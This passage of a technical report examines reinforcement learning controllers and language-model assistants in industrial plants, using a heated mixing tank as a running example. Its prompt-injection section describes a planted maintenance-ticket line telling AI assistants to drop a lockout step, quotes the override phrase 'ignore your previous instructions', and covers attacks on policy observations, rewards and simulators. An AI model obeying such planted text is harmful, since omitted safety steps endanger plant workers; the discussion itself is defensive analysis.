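Reinforcement learning does most of its calculation during training, and in service the policy usually just converts a state into an action. This can help where MPC is slow or hard to formulate. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of on/off decisions, uncertain disturbances and strongly nonlinear processes. It also notes that standard reinforcement learning doesn't inherently ensure that a process is stable or that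 it settles exactly at its setpoint.

MPC is also easier to change and review than a trained policy. If an engineer lowers the tank's upper limit from 65 to 63 °C, MPC applies the new limit at its next calculation, whereas a trained policy needs retraining or an external restriction. Bloor and colleagues describe hybrids that keep some of this advantage. In one, a policy plans the setpoints while MPC below it enforces the limits. Such a hybrid should be easier to approve than a policy alone, because the part that acts directly on the process stays conventional.

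Suppliers may say that reinforcement learning avoids the work of building a physical model. Whether that is true depends on where the policy learns.

### Learning in a simulator, from records or on the plant

Training in a simulator lets a policy make dangerous mistakes without causing harm, but building the simulator is often as much work as building the model for MPC, and the policy also learns the simulator's errors.

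Historical data avoids this work, but it shows only what the previous controller did. If the tank has always stayed at 60 °C, its records can't show what happens at 64 °C. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at two large sites, where a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tried to reduce the energy used for cooling. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions never varied. A model trained on its records often predicted energy use well without using the actions at all, so its average error didn't reveal that it was useless for choosing between them. The team found the problem by changing one action at a time, for example moving a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5 °F, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected.

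Learning on the live plant provides the right data, but slowly. The cooling system recorded one example every five minutes, or about 300 a day, and the building's manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far. TR 5469's table doesn't allow such learning in service above level D.

### Why a policy's errors differ from prediction errors

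A policy that heats a tank too much changes the state of the tank, whereas a soft sensor that reads 2 mg per litre too high doesn't change the amount of by-product in it. The policy's next decision therefore starts from a warmer state, which may be outside its training range. Most policies heat less when the tank is warm, which often corrects the error, but nothing guarantees this outside the training range. The plant's new records then come mostly from states that the policy's actions produced, so retraining on them may add little information about the alternatives.

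Choosing the action with the best prediction also favours actions whose benefits the model overestimates. The cooling system scored up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step. If all of them would use the same energy, and the model's predictions had independent errors of about 1%, the action with the lowest predicted energy use would look about 4.4% better than it was. Errors for similar actions aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a model that is accurate on average can still mislead an optimiser. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by training several models and marking down actions on which the models disagreed.

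Exploration does the opposite, favouring actions whose results are uncertain. Five minutes at full power warms a full tank by 1.8 °C, but the same heating warms 600 litres, the lowest level at which the interlock allows heating, by 6 °C. In the cooling trials, the system explored only actions that its model predicted would stay within the limits. This is sensible, but the model is least reliable for the actions that exploration is meant to test.

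### A reward that leaves something out

A policy can also do exactly what its reward specifies and still damage the plant. Suppose the tank's optimiser can choose between two strategies for a day. Steady heating saves 4 units of energy cost and switches the heater's relay twice. Rapid cycling follows every small price movement, saving 6 units but switching the relay 60 times. The designer can subtract a penalty for each switching:

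| Strategy | Saving | Switchings | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty of 0.02 | Reward with penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady heating | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.96 | 3.8 |
| Rapid cycling | 6 | 60 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |

Rapid cycling earns the highest reward unless the penalty for each switching is more than about 0.034 units. An engineer who counts only the cost of wear could easily set it lower. If a unit of reward is worth 10 cents and a $200 relay lasts 100,000 switchings, each switching costs 0.2 cents, or 0.02 units. This calculation leaves out the main danger, which is that a worn relay may weld shut.

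Even a penalty of 0.1 doesn't rule out cycling. On a day when volatile prices raise the saving from cycling to 10 units, cycling earns a reward of 4 and again beats steady heating. A fixed limit of, say, ten switchings a day would limit cycling whatever the price.

Published rewards can be incomplete too. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to run a factory's air compressors. Their reward subtracts the energy cost, a penalty for excessive switching, and a penalty for pressure above a reference value. As printed, it has no penalty for low pressure, so leaving every compressor off would earn the maximum reward of zero. The trained policy didn't do this, so the simulator presumably enforced a lower pressure limit that the formula doesn't show.

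### From the simulator to the ETA Research Factory

The ETA heating network has a gas boiler, two heat stores and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity. Lademann and colleagues analyse a policy that chose every three minutes which equipment to run. The policy was trained in a simulator calibrated with plant data. Over two days, the simulator's energy totals were within 5% to 6% of measurements. The reward accounted for operating costs, low temperatures and frequent starts.

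| Measure | Rules, simulated for 90 days | Policy, simulated for 90 days | Rules, live for 3 days | Policy, live for 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The policy cut costs by 18% in the simulator, but in the factory it cost 4% more than the rules. Each controller ran for only three days, from different starting conditions, so the evidence for such a small cost difference is weak, but the much larger temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. Matching total energy over two days evidently didn't show how the plant would respond to the policy's unusual choices, such as constantly switching one heat store between charging and discharging and never using the second heat and power unit.

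In simulation, the average run fell from 15.6 to 4.4 hours even though the reward penalised each start, which parallels the behaviour of the tank's relay. A separate rule enforced the manufacturer's minimum run time by preventing the policy from stopping a unit within three hours of starting it.

As a fallback, the factory's PLC also restored rule-based control whenever the water temperature in the buffer store left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), until the temperature recovered. Local control of pumps and valves stayed active throughout. The policy operated stably with these safeguards, but it did not improve on the rules it replaced.

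### Trials in commercial cooling

Luo and colleagues' trials are older but provide much better evidence of savings. They took place at a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned system and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The analysis excluded the first two hours after every changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned system used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the complex.

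Trane had tuned its controller before the trials, so the comparison was reasonably fair. But both trials took place between warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The results therefore don't show what the system would save over a whole year.

The learned system worked under 83 limits. Software could guarantee the 59 that applied to its commands by discarding any command that broke one. The other 24 applied to later measurements, such as water temperatures, which also depend on the weather and the building, so the system could only predict whether it would meet them. At one site, it met them about as often as the old controller did. The building's own control system also checked each command, and the old controller took over when the learned system found no acceptable action. This can happen simply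 because managers specify conflicting limits.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as two field experiments, not as a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling, an often-cited precedent, unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to theirs. Their system predicts the results of many actions and picks one, so reinforcement learning and predictive control are hard to tell apart here.

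### Distillation at Yokkaichi

The longest industrial deployment is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa (2022) supplied the policy and reports that it controlled the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS formally adopted the policy after almost a year of tests, and that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, an ENEOS manager says the policy has run for more than four years.

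The policy learned in a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past records and live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy controlled the valves directly only after this review, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms, interlocks and safety systems still active. Operators could stop it and return to ordinary control.

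The 40% figure comes from the companies, which compared the policy with earlier manual operation rather than alternating days between the two. It covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. The companies say that conventional automatic control couldn't do this job, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would beat a well-designed MPC system elsewhere. But four years of routine use is good evidence that a plant can run such a policy for a long time when the policy has a narrow task and independent safeguards.

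Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated policies at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar sequence of training in a simulator, checking the policies, and connecting them to a control system with existing safety functions. Cook (2025) reports reductions of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% in power. These are vendor figures, and we can't tell how much of the saving came from the policies without knowing how the comparison was designed.

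The compressed-air study by Bezold and colleagues used data from a working tool factory, but its policy never controlled a real compressor. The policy learned in a simulator based on about two weeks of readings from three 30 kW compressors, and was then tested against recorded demand. The 4% energy saving comes from one representative day. The calibrated ETA simulator had energy errors larger than 4%, so a saving of this size needs to be confirmed in a live trial.

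### Limits on average violations

Constrained learning keeps safety limits separate from the reward. Let $c_t$ be 1 when the plant breaks a limit at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Over a run of $H$ steps, the algorithm maximises the expected return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted average number of violations. Many algorithms do this by raising a penalty during training until the average is low enough, so the designer doesn't have to guess its size.

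A limit on the average number of violations still allows individual violations. If $d$ is 0.1 per batch, a policy can complete 99 batches without a violation, have ten in the next, and still comply. Bloor and colleagues say that meeting constraints in expectation is typically not enough for most engineering systems. If the tank's policy averages 0.1 excursions above 80 °C a month and they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 70%.

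Setting $d$ to zero would in theory rule out violations, but only under the conditions in the simulator, and no finite number of runs can confirm it. After 3,000 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 runs, at 95% confidence.

A chance constraint instead requires the plant to stay within its limits with a stated probability. Its strictness depends on the period that probability covers. A 99% probability at each three-minute step still permits an average of 4.8 violations a day, while a 99% probability of no violations in a whole year is far stricter. Neither replaces a safety filter, which checks each command after training.

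### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a test for deciding whether to deploy a finished policy. They run it in a simulator with stresses such as sensor noise, delayed actuators and drift. Each run gets a score,

$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right)$$

where $v$ is the rate of violations, $c$ measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. This threshold doesn't mean freedom from violations. A violation rate of 20% lowers the score by only 0.1, so the run can still pass if the other two terms are small.

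DEPLOY-RL searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, because testing every combination of stresses would waste simulations on conditions that are obviously one or the other. After each run, it updates a statistical model that predicts the score for untried conditions and the uncertainty of that prediction. For the next test, it favours conditions with a predicted score close to 0.8, high uncertainty, and a high likelihood of occurring in service. The search took 152 simulations on average, compared with 185 for an existing boundary search and 280 and 320 for two other testing methods. Most of the improvement over those two methods therefore comes from searching for the boundary, rather than from how DEPLOY-RL does it.

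The second stage uses these results to estimate the policy's risk. The operator specifies a "deployment contract", which describes how often each kind of condition will occur. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful. The policy's risk is the share of conditions drawn from the contract in which it fails, and a policy counts as unsafe if its risk is above 5%. A neural network predicts the risk, and a calibration step adds a margin based on how much the network underestimated the risk of 500 other policies. DEPLOY-RL approves the policy if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the predicted risk alone is above 5%. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the process.

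DEPLOY-RL guarantees that, averaged over many candidate policies, the probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. That 10% is a share of all candidates, not just the approved ones, so if DEPLOY-RL approved 30% of candidates, as many as a third of the approved policies could be unsafe. If only 8% of candidates were unsafe, it could approve every candidate and still meet the guarantee.

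The guarantee also depends on assumptions that could easily fail in a plant. The candidate must come from the same population as the calibration policies, and developers must keep the data for the boundary search, the network's training and the calibration separate. A supplier who trains 50 policies and submits the best one breaks the first assumption. Calibration also requires a lot of computation. Jang and colleagues suggest 500 simulations per policy for reliable labels, so labelling 500 policies takes 250,000 simulations.

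In simulations of papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, a standard benchmark, an average of 4.4% of policies deployed using DEPLOY-RL were unsafe. The rate was 8.6% for the best competing test, 11.4% to 14.2% for three constrained-learning methods, and 29.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning without a test. Robust MPC, the kind of controller used when DEPLOY-RL abstains, had a rate of 11.2%, so falling back on a conventional controller didn't guarantee safety in these simulations.

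This depends on the contract matching the plant. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4% to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced that share to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues recommend combining the test with checks of the simulator and a period in shadow mode, in which the policy receives live data but can't affect the process.

### Attacks on observations, rewards and simulators

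An attacker can control what a policy does without changing it, by feeding it false observations. Some observations come from outside the plant. The ETA policy, for example, receives electricity prices through an external data interface. If an intruder sent the tank's optimiser a price that alternated between high and low every three minutes, the optimiser could switch the heater up to 480 times a day. A relay that lasts 100,000 switchings would wear out in about seven months, even though every temperature reading would be true and every setpoint would be within limits.

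Attacks on the reward can affect a policy during training, and also in service if it keeps learning. In the tank example, with a penalty of 0.1, steady heating scores 3.8 and rapid cycling scores 0. If an intruder alters the switching counter so that it records only 20 of the 60 switchings, rapid cycling scores 4, and the next training run will favour it even if the intruder has left by then. A slow change in a sensor can have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues found that their policy learned to compensate for some badly calibrated sensors. This is useful for ordinary drift, but the same ability could lead a policy to adapt to an attacker's gradual offset as if it were ordinary drift.

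A simulator is a set of files, often on an office network or at a supplier. An intruder who removes low tank levels from those files can produce a policy that has never learned how quickly 600 litres heats up. Tests in the same simulator won't reveal the problem. The rise from 4.4% to 19.4% in Jang and colleagues' tests indicates the possible damage, since it shows what happens when tested conditions don't match real ones. Nobody chose that mismatch to cause harm, so a deliberate attack could do worse. Bezold and colleagues call for more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such policies for safety-critical systems.

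A plant can reduce these risks by getting prices from two sources, counting switching operations in the PLC, and signing the simulator files as carefully as the policy.

### Evidence to require before closed-loop use

The supplier should disclose the whole reward, including the weights, and calculate it for deliberately bad strategies. For the tank, these could be leaving the heater off, cycling it rapidly, and holding the temperature just below the trip. If any scores better than normal operation, the reward needs correcting before anyone tests the policy.

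Engineers should then vary one input at a time and check how the policy responds. Bezold and colleagues held the air pressure at each of several values while varying the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, to see whether the output changed sensibly. For the tank, raising the temperature with everything else fixed should never increase the heater power.

If the policy learned in a simulator, the supplier should list the actions that the policy takes much more often than the old controller did, and show that the simulator correctly predicts their effects on the real plant. Accuracy on actions that the old controller already took is weak evidence that the simulator is right about the others. The claimed saving should also be larger than the simulator's error.

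Having operators enter the policy's recommendations by hand at first, as at Yokkaichi, can expose bad decisions before they cause harm. But it can't fully test closed-loop control, because the operators correct the policy's mistakes before they accumulate. The plant should therefore record every rejected recommendation and the reason for it, and begin automatic control with narrow limits and someone watching.

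The live comparison should be against a well-tuned conventional controller, preferably with the two running on alternate days. If daily energy use still varies by 10% after correcting for weather and production, the comparison needs at least 50 days with each controller to distinguish a 4% saving from chance. With only three days each, it could detect only differences of about 16% or more.

The plant should test the return to conventional control from the worst states the policy can reach, as well as from steady operation. It should also report how often control returns to the conventional system, because otherwise the fallback's results may be attributed to the policy. Operators need permission to stop the policy without asking first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the Yokkaichi team recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop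 it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of.

Finally, every result should be reported with the exact version of the policy that produced it. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that a new version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but a buyer would need to know which version ran for the 35 days, which one saved the steam, and which one the supplier now offers.

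## Large language models that answer questions and give advice

A language model that only answers questions can't move a valve, so its mistakes affect the process only when people act on them. Plants can use such a model to explain alarms, answer maintenance questions and find procedures. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes such an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for equipment that reproduces heat and flow in a small nuclear reactor. In the developers' own tests, it cited sensor readings correctly and recommended a procedure in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, which is so detailed that an operator following it would almost be carrying out the model's commands.

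### How a model generates an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model calculates a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The temperature setting, $\tau$, controls how often less probable tokens appear.

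Suppose an operator asks when the mixing tank's safety system trips, and the answer so far is "The heater trips at". With $\tau = 1$, the next token might be 85 with 60% probability, 80 with 25% and 90 with 15%. Two operators who ask the same question would get different numbers 56% of the time. At $\tau = 0.3$, the value used for the reactor assistant, the probabilities become 94%, 5% and 1%, and the two answers differ 11% of the time. At $\tau = 0$, the software always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. If 80 had been the most probable token, a low temperature would produce the same wrong answer nearly every time.

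Training teaches a large language model to predict text, and when asked for a number it will usually produce a plausible one even if neither its training data nor its input contains the correct one. Many hallucinations arise this way. The words around the number are almost certain to be the same whichever number the model gives, so a wrong answer is as fluent as a right one. The model produces phrases such as "I am certain" by the same process, so they aren't good evidence that the answer is correct either.

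Explanations can be misleading too. In *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark of maintenance questions (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), five experts rated the reasoning that Mistral Large gave on 27 questions. Their ratings were mostly favourable, yet the model got 37% of the whole benchmark wrong. The 27 questions may have been easier than average, but a buyer still shouldn't accept sensible explanations as a substitute for checking the answers.

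### Retrieving plant documents

A general model has probably never seen the tank's manual. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe retrieval-augmented generation as a way to address outdated knowledge and hallucination. Software splits the plant's documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

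$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $d$ is a passage's. The software copies the best-matching passages, often about five, into the model's input along with the question. The model still generates its answer token by token, but it is usually much more likely to output the correct number when that number is in the input.

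Searching by meaning is useful because technicians describe the same fault in different words. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of searching five years of maintenance logs for related pump failures.

Vector search is less good at finding exact facts. *CAMB* (2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, found that the models that produce these vectors were good at matching similar meanings but limited at retrieving specific facts. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives one reason. If a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", the old and new versions are almost equally similar to a question about it.

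### Four failures at the mixing tank

Suppose an operator asks how hot the tank can run during cleaning. The manual contains no cleaning limit, but the assistant answers 80 °C, which is plausible for a hot wash but only 5 °C below the trip. Models are also weak on exact values that do exist. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on single-choice questions drawn from industrial documents, without giving them the documents. The models averaged 54% on questions about specific values and at least 64% on every type of question about principles or reasoning. The operator can detect an invented limit by asking for the document, page and revision, and then opening that page, since the model can invent a page number too.

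The second failure is an answer for the wrong equipment revision. Suppose the tank's previous heating element sat lower, and the plant raised the interlock's minimum level from 20% to 30% when it fitted the current one. The assistant retrieves the old manual and answers that heating is fine at 25%. When the heater doesn't start, the operator may blame the level sensor and ask for an interlock bypass, which would let the element heat while exposed. Comparing the answer's revision and part number with the heater's nameplate would reveal the mistake.

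*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) measured this problem with 100 questions about software documents that exist in several versions. Ordinary retrieval answered 58% of all questions correctly, and 55% of those that named a version. A system that recorded versions and searched only the relevant ones answered 90% of all questions correctly, and 100% of those that named a version. Only 20 questions named a version, so the true error rate for such questions could be as high as 14%. Plant manuals may be harder, because the right version depends on which parts the plant has installed.

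A correct procedure can also be dangerous in the wrong plant state. If the tank holds 1,000 litres at 70 °C, adding 250 litres at 20 °C brings it back to 60 °C. If it holds 1,900 litres, the same cooling takes 475 litres, but there is room for only 100. An operator who follows the procedure will spill hot liquid, even though the assistant quoted it perfectly. The operator can prevent this by checking the procedure's starting conditions against the live level and temperature. (The same dependence on machine state matters even more for models that issue commands.)

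The hardest failure to notice is an omitted warning. A maintenance manual might put "lock out the power supply" in a box at the start of a chapter and the steps for opening the heater's terminal cover two pages later. Retrieval systems often split documents into passages of about 500 tokens (roughly 380 words), so the search may return the steps without the warning. The answer looks correct, and the operator can detect the omission only by reading the original. A procedure tool should therefore open the complete approved document at the right place instead of paraphrasing it.

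### Explaining alarms

An alarm message describes a fault poorly. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents help operate chemical processes, sets a high alarm when a reading reaches a threshold and clears it only when the reading falls more than a small margin below it. With a threshold of 65 °C and a margin of 1 °C, a tank that has cooled from 66 to 64.5 °C still shows the alarm. An assistant that receives only the alarm list may wrongly report that the tank is too hot. Acknowledging the alarm doesn't change the process or release an interlock, and *OperAItor* points out that the right response depends on the condition behind the alarm.

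With better inputs, models can be good at finding that condition. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 trends, margins to each limit and controller diagnostics from the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. The model identified the cause in all 15 safety-critical runs, while a table of fixed rules with the same information identified it in two. The model also controlled the simulated plant, but its diagnoses are the relevant result for a model that only gives advice.

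The 15 runs repeated five disturbances with different measurement noise, so they are not 15 independent faults. The model chose from a list of 12 diagnoses and was scored as correct if it gave the right one at any point in a run, but an operator may have to act on the first answer. In one run at a lower reasoning setting, the same model misdiagnosed a change in feed composition as a sticking valve.

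### Scores on industrial questions

The two largest recent tests cover different tasks. Wang and colleagues tested 18 models on 43,282 questions from seven industries, including power, chemicals and metallurgy. De Silva and colleagues tested 29 models on 6,690 multiple-choice questions, mostly about what a technician should check when a monitoring rule raises an alert. The table compares the best model in each test with two small open models, which a plant can download and run on modest hardware.

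| Test | Best model | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial knowledge | GPT-6-sol, 83% | 67% | 46% |
| Maintenance actions, usually four options | Claude Opus 4.6, 74% | 46% | 39% |
| Maintenance actions, ten options | Claude Opus 4.6, 60% | 20% | 19% |

Results for small models are therefore a poor guide to the best current ones, and vice versa. But Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, was only about four points behind the leader on both versions of the maintenance test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within a point of the leader on the four-option version, too close to rank. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

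Nine practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of the maintenance questions, which counts in the models' favour. But it doesn't show that the models understand maintenance better than technicians do, because a simple program that picked the option most similar in meaning to the question scored 53%. When each question had ten options, the program scored 39%, beating 14 of the 29 language models.

De Silva and colleagues also reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "below" became "above", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original answer no longer followed from the rule, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" on more than 24% of the questions. A model with this weakness might give the same advice whether the tank's level is above or below 30%.

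Changing the phrasing and the order of the options on the ten-option test also caused errors. Claude Opus 4.6 answered both versions correctly for only 48% of the questions, so nearly one in five of its correct answers became wrong after a change that shouldn't have affected them.

Operators don't usually get a list of answers to choose from. Wang and colleagues included questions with written answers, but the scores depended heavily on the grader. Of the three language models they used as graders, the main one gave scores about 14 percentage points higher than the other two. A supplier who reports 85% on written answers should therefore say who or what graded them.

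### ADMITBench

A correct diagnosis can still lead to bad advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the recommended action separately from the diagnosis. Software converts the assistant's response into a structured record that includes the action, the diagnosis, the evidence cited, the checks made and a fallback. It then compares the record with a plant profile, a versioned set of files describing the equipment, hazards and procedures. The two published profiles cover a distillation column and a stirred-tank reactor with a cooling jacket.

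A record has to pass five gates. The tank examples below are illustrations, not cases from the benchmark.

| Gate | What it checks | Advice for the mixing tank that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and matches the profile | Open a cooling valve that the tank doesn't have |
| T1 | The evidence is available, valid and consistent with the plant's state | Heat at a level of 25%, citing the old manual |
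| T2 | The advice addresses the relevant hazard | Recalibrate the sensor while the temperature is still rising |
| T3 | The action fits the assistant's authority, the procedure and its preconditions | Open the terminal cover without locking out the power |
| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable over a fixed period | Raise the setpoint so far that the tank later reaches its trip |

Records that pass all five gates get an overall score for comparison:

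$$A = 0.15s_1 + 0.15s_2 + 0.20s_3 + 0.30s_4 + 0.20s_5$$

Each $s$ is between 0 and 1. The first four measure quality at gates T1 to T4, and $s_5$ measures usefulness. Advice that completely breaks the plant's procedures gets no score because of the gates. Without them, it could still score 0.8 if it was perfect otherwise.

What the assistant may do also depends on its authority. A purely advisory system can explain, recommend a check or refer the problem to someone else, but a direct instruction to operate equipment counts as a failure. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" are acceptable answers when the evidence is poor, so a cautious model isn't penalised for declining to guess.

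Misra and colleagues publish no model scores, so nobody can cite ADMITBench as evidence that a particular assistant gives good advice. The same team wrote both profiles, and a supplier could tune a product to the public test cases. The gates also depend on the profile, so if the plant moves the interlock to 30% and leaves 20% in the profile, the test will approve the wrong answer. A site-specific profile would take substantial engineering work, but it seems worthwhile for an assistant that operators consult during faults.

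### Instructions hidden in manuals, tickets and logs

The model receives the developer's instructions, the operator's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train the model to treat them differently, but the same calculation processes them all and nothing enforces the separation. A PLC reads a temperature as a number and never runs it as part of its program, but a language model has no equivalent barrier between data and instructions.

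Prompt injection exploits this. Suppose a contractor adds a line to a maintenance ticket telling AI assistants to leave the lockout step out of any answer about the heater. When an operator asks about the heater weeks later, the search retrieves the ticket and the model omits the step. The contractor never needed access to the control network. If the logs include device names, someone who can rename a device might do the same through log text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection and lists PDFs, emails and tickets among its routes.

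An attacker could also put a false statement in the ticket instead of an instruction, for example that the plant has approved bypassing the 85 °C trip during cleaning. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly might repeat this, because it looks like an ordinary fact in a plant record.

Filters can remove obvious attacks, such as "ignore your previous instructions". Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that filters based on wording are fragile because attackers can change the formatting, characters or language. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each malicious passage, independently of the others, an attacker who submits 20 different passages has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A filter that looks for commands will probably miss the false statement about the trip.

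Restricting which sources the assistant can search is more effective. If it can retrieve only approved manuals when someone asks about the trip or an interlock, the contractor's ticket never reaches the model. However, tickets often contain the most useful maintenance history, so a plant could still let the assistant search them for other questions, with each passage labelled by author and date. The restriction won't stop an attack hidden in an approved supplier manual, so someone needs to check new documents for hidden text before adding them. Giving the assistant read-only access limits the damage further, although it could still mislead an operator or reveal documents.

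### Engineering data on outside servers

If another company hosts the assistant, each question and the passages retrieved to answer it leave the plant. At 50 questions a day, with five passages of 512 tokens per question, the plant would send out about 128,000 tokens a day, or some 96,000 words, although many passages would repeat. Over a few months, the host could receive most of the documents that operators ask about.

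CISA and its partners give high priority to protecting engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams and safety-related information. Unlike most process readings, a diagram of the tank's trip circuit stays useful to an attacker for years. Users' questions to the model can also be revealing. An outsider who reads "Why does the trip still work when I bypass this sensor?" learns something about the protection.

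The agencies advise owners not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside parties. They point out that companies based abroad may have to comply with foreign governments' directions. If a plant uses an outside host, it should have a written policy that covers where the data goes, how long the host keeps it and whether the host can train on it. The agencies also suggest inspecting prompts and outputs for sensitive data.

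Running an open model on the plant's own servers avoids this transfer. The results for Qwen3.6-35B suggest that this need not reduce quality much, though the smallest models do much worse. With Llama 3 8B, only 55% of answers were correct, even with Huwiler and colleagues' version-aware retrieval. A local system also needs access controls on each document, or a visitor who can use the chat could read the safety system's drawings.

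### Whether advice stays advisory

CISA and its partners judge that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and its hallucinations could give operators false information. They published this judgement in December 2025 without test data, and models have improved since, but it still looks right. GPT-6-sol scored 83% on a general exam of industrial knowledge, getting 17 in every hundred questions wrong, while the example trip on the mixing tank fails once in a hundred demands. These rates aren't directly comparable, but a safety function needs evidence of its own failure rate, which a general exam can't provide.

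The case for advisory use is much stronger. An assistant can search thousands of pages in seconds, including at night when no specialist is on site. Leading models correctly answered 10 of 12 maintenance questions that every practitioner on De Silva and colleagues' panel got wrong. Many mistakes also do little harm. If the assistant suggests checking the wrong valve first, a technician may lose ten minutes. It is most useful for questions like this, where correct answers are easy to confirm and mistakes waste little time.

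This argument depends on the operator catching mistakes. If a share $w$ of answers is wrong and operators catch a share $c$ of those, the share of all answers that are wrong and go uncaught is

$$u = w(1-c)$$

If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and operators catch 90% of the mistakes, one answer in 200 is wrong and goes unnoticed. If operators catch only 20% of the mistakes during an emergency, that rises to one in 25, even though the model's error rate is the same.

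The main reason $c$ might fall is lack of time. Suppose the operator needs eight minutes: one to read an alarm, one to question the assistant, and six to open the source and compare it with the plant. If the heater sticks on with the tank full, the operator has around 70 minutes before the trip, which is enough to finish the check. With 200 litres in the tank and the interlock also not working, the operator has only seven minutes, which is not enough. An operator who follows the answer without finishing the check has let the model make the decision, however the procedure describes the model's role.

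It is uncertain how often operators would do this. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can make operators miss safety information and lose manual skills, but it cites no trials. Misra and colleagues warn that a confident wrong answer can contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They leave measuring this bias to operator studies. A plant can test its own operators on a training simulator by inserting wrong answers and comparing how many of those answers they catch with and without a time limit.

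Until it has done so, the plant should assume that the assistant's output is only advisory when operators have time to check it. For alarms that don't leave enough time, the assistant should be switched off and the screen should show a response that engineers wrote and approved in advance. An assistant that operators rely on in an emergency would also be hard to place at level D under TR 5469.

### Evidence to require before operators use an assistant

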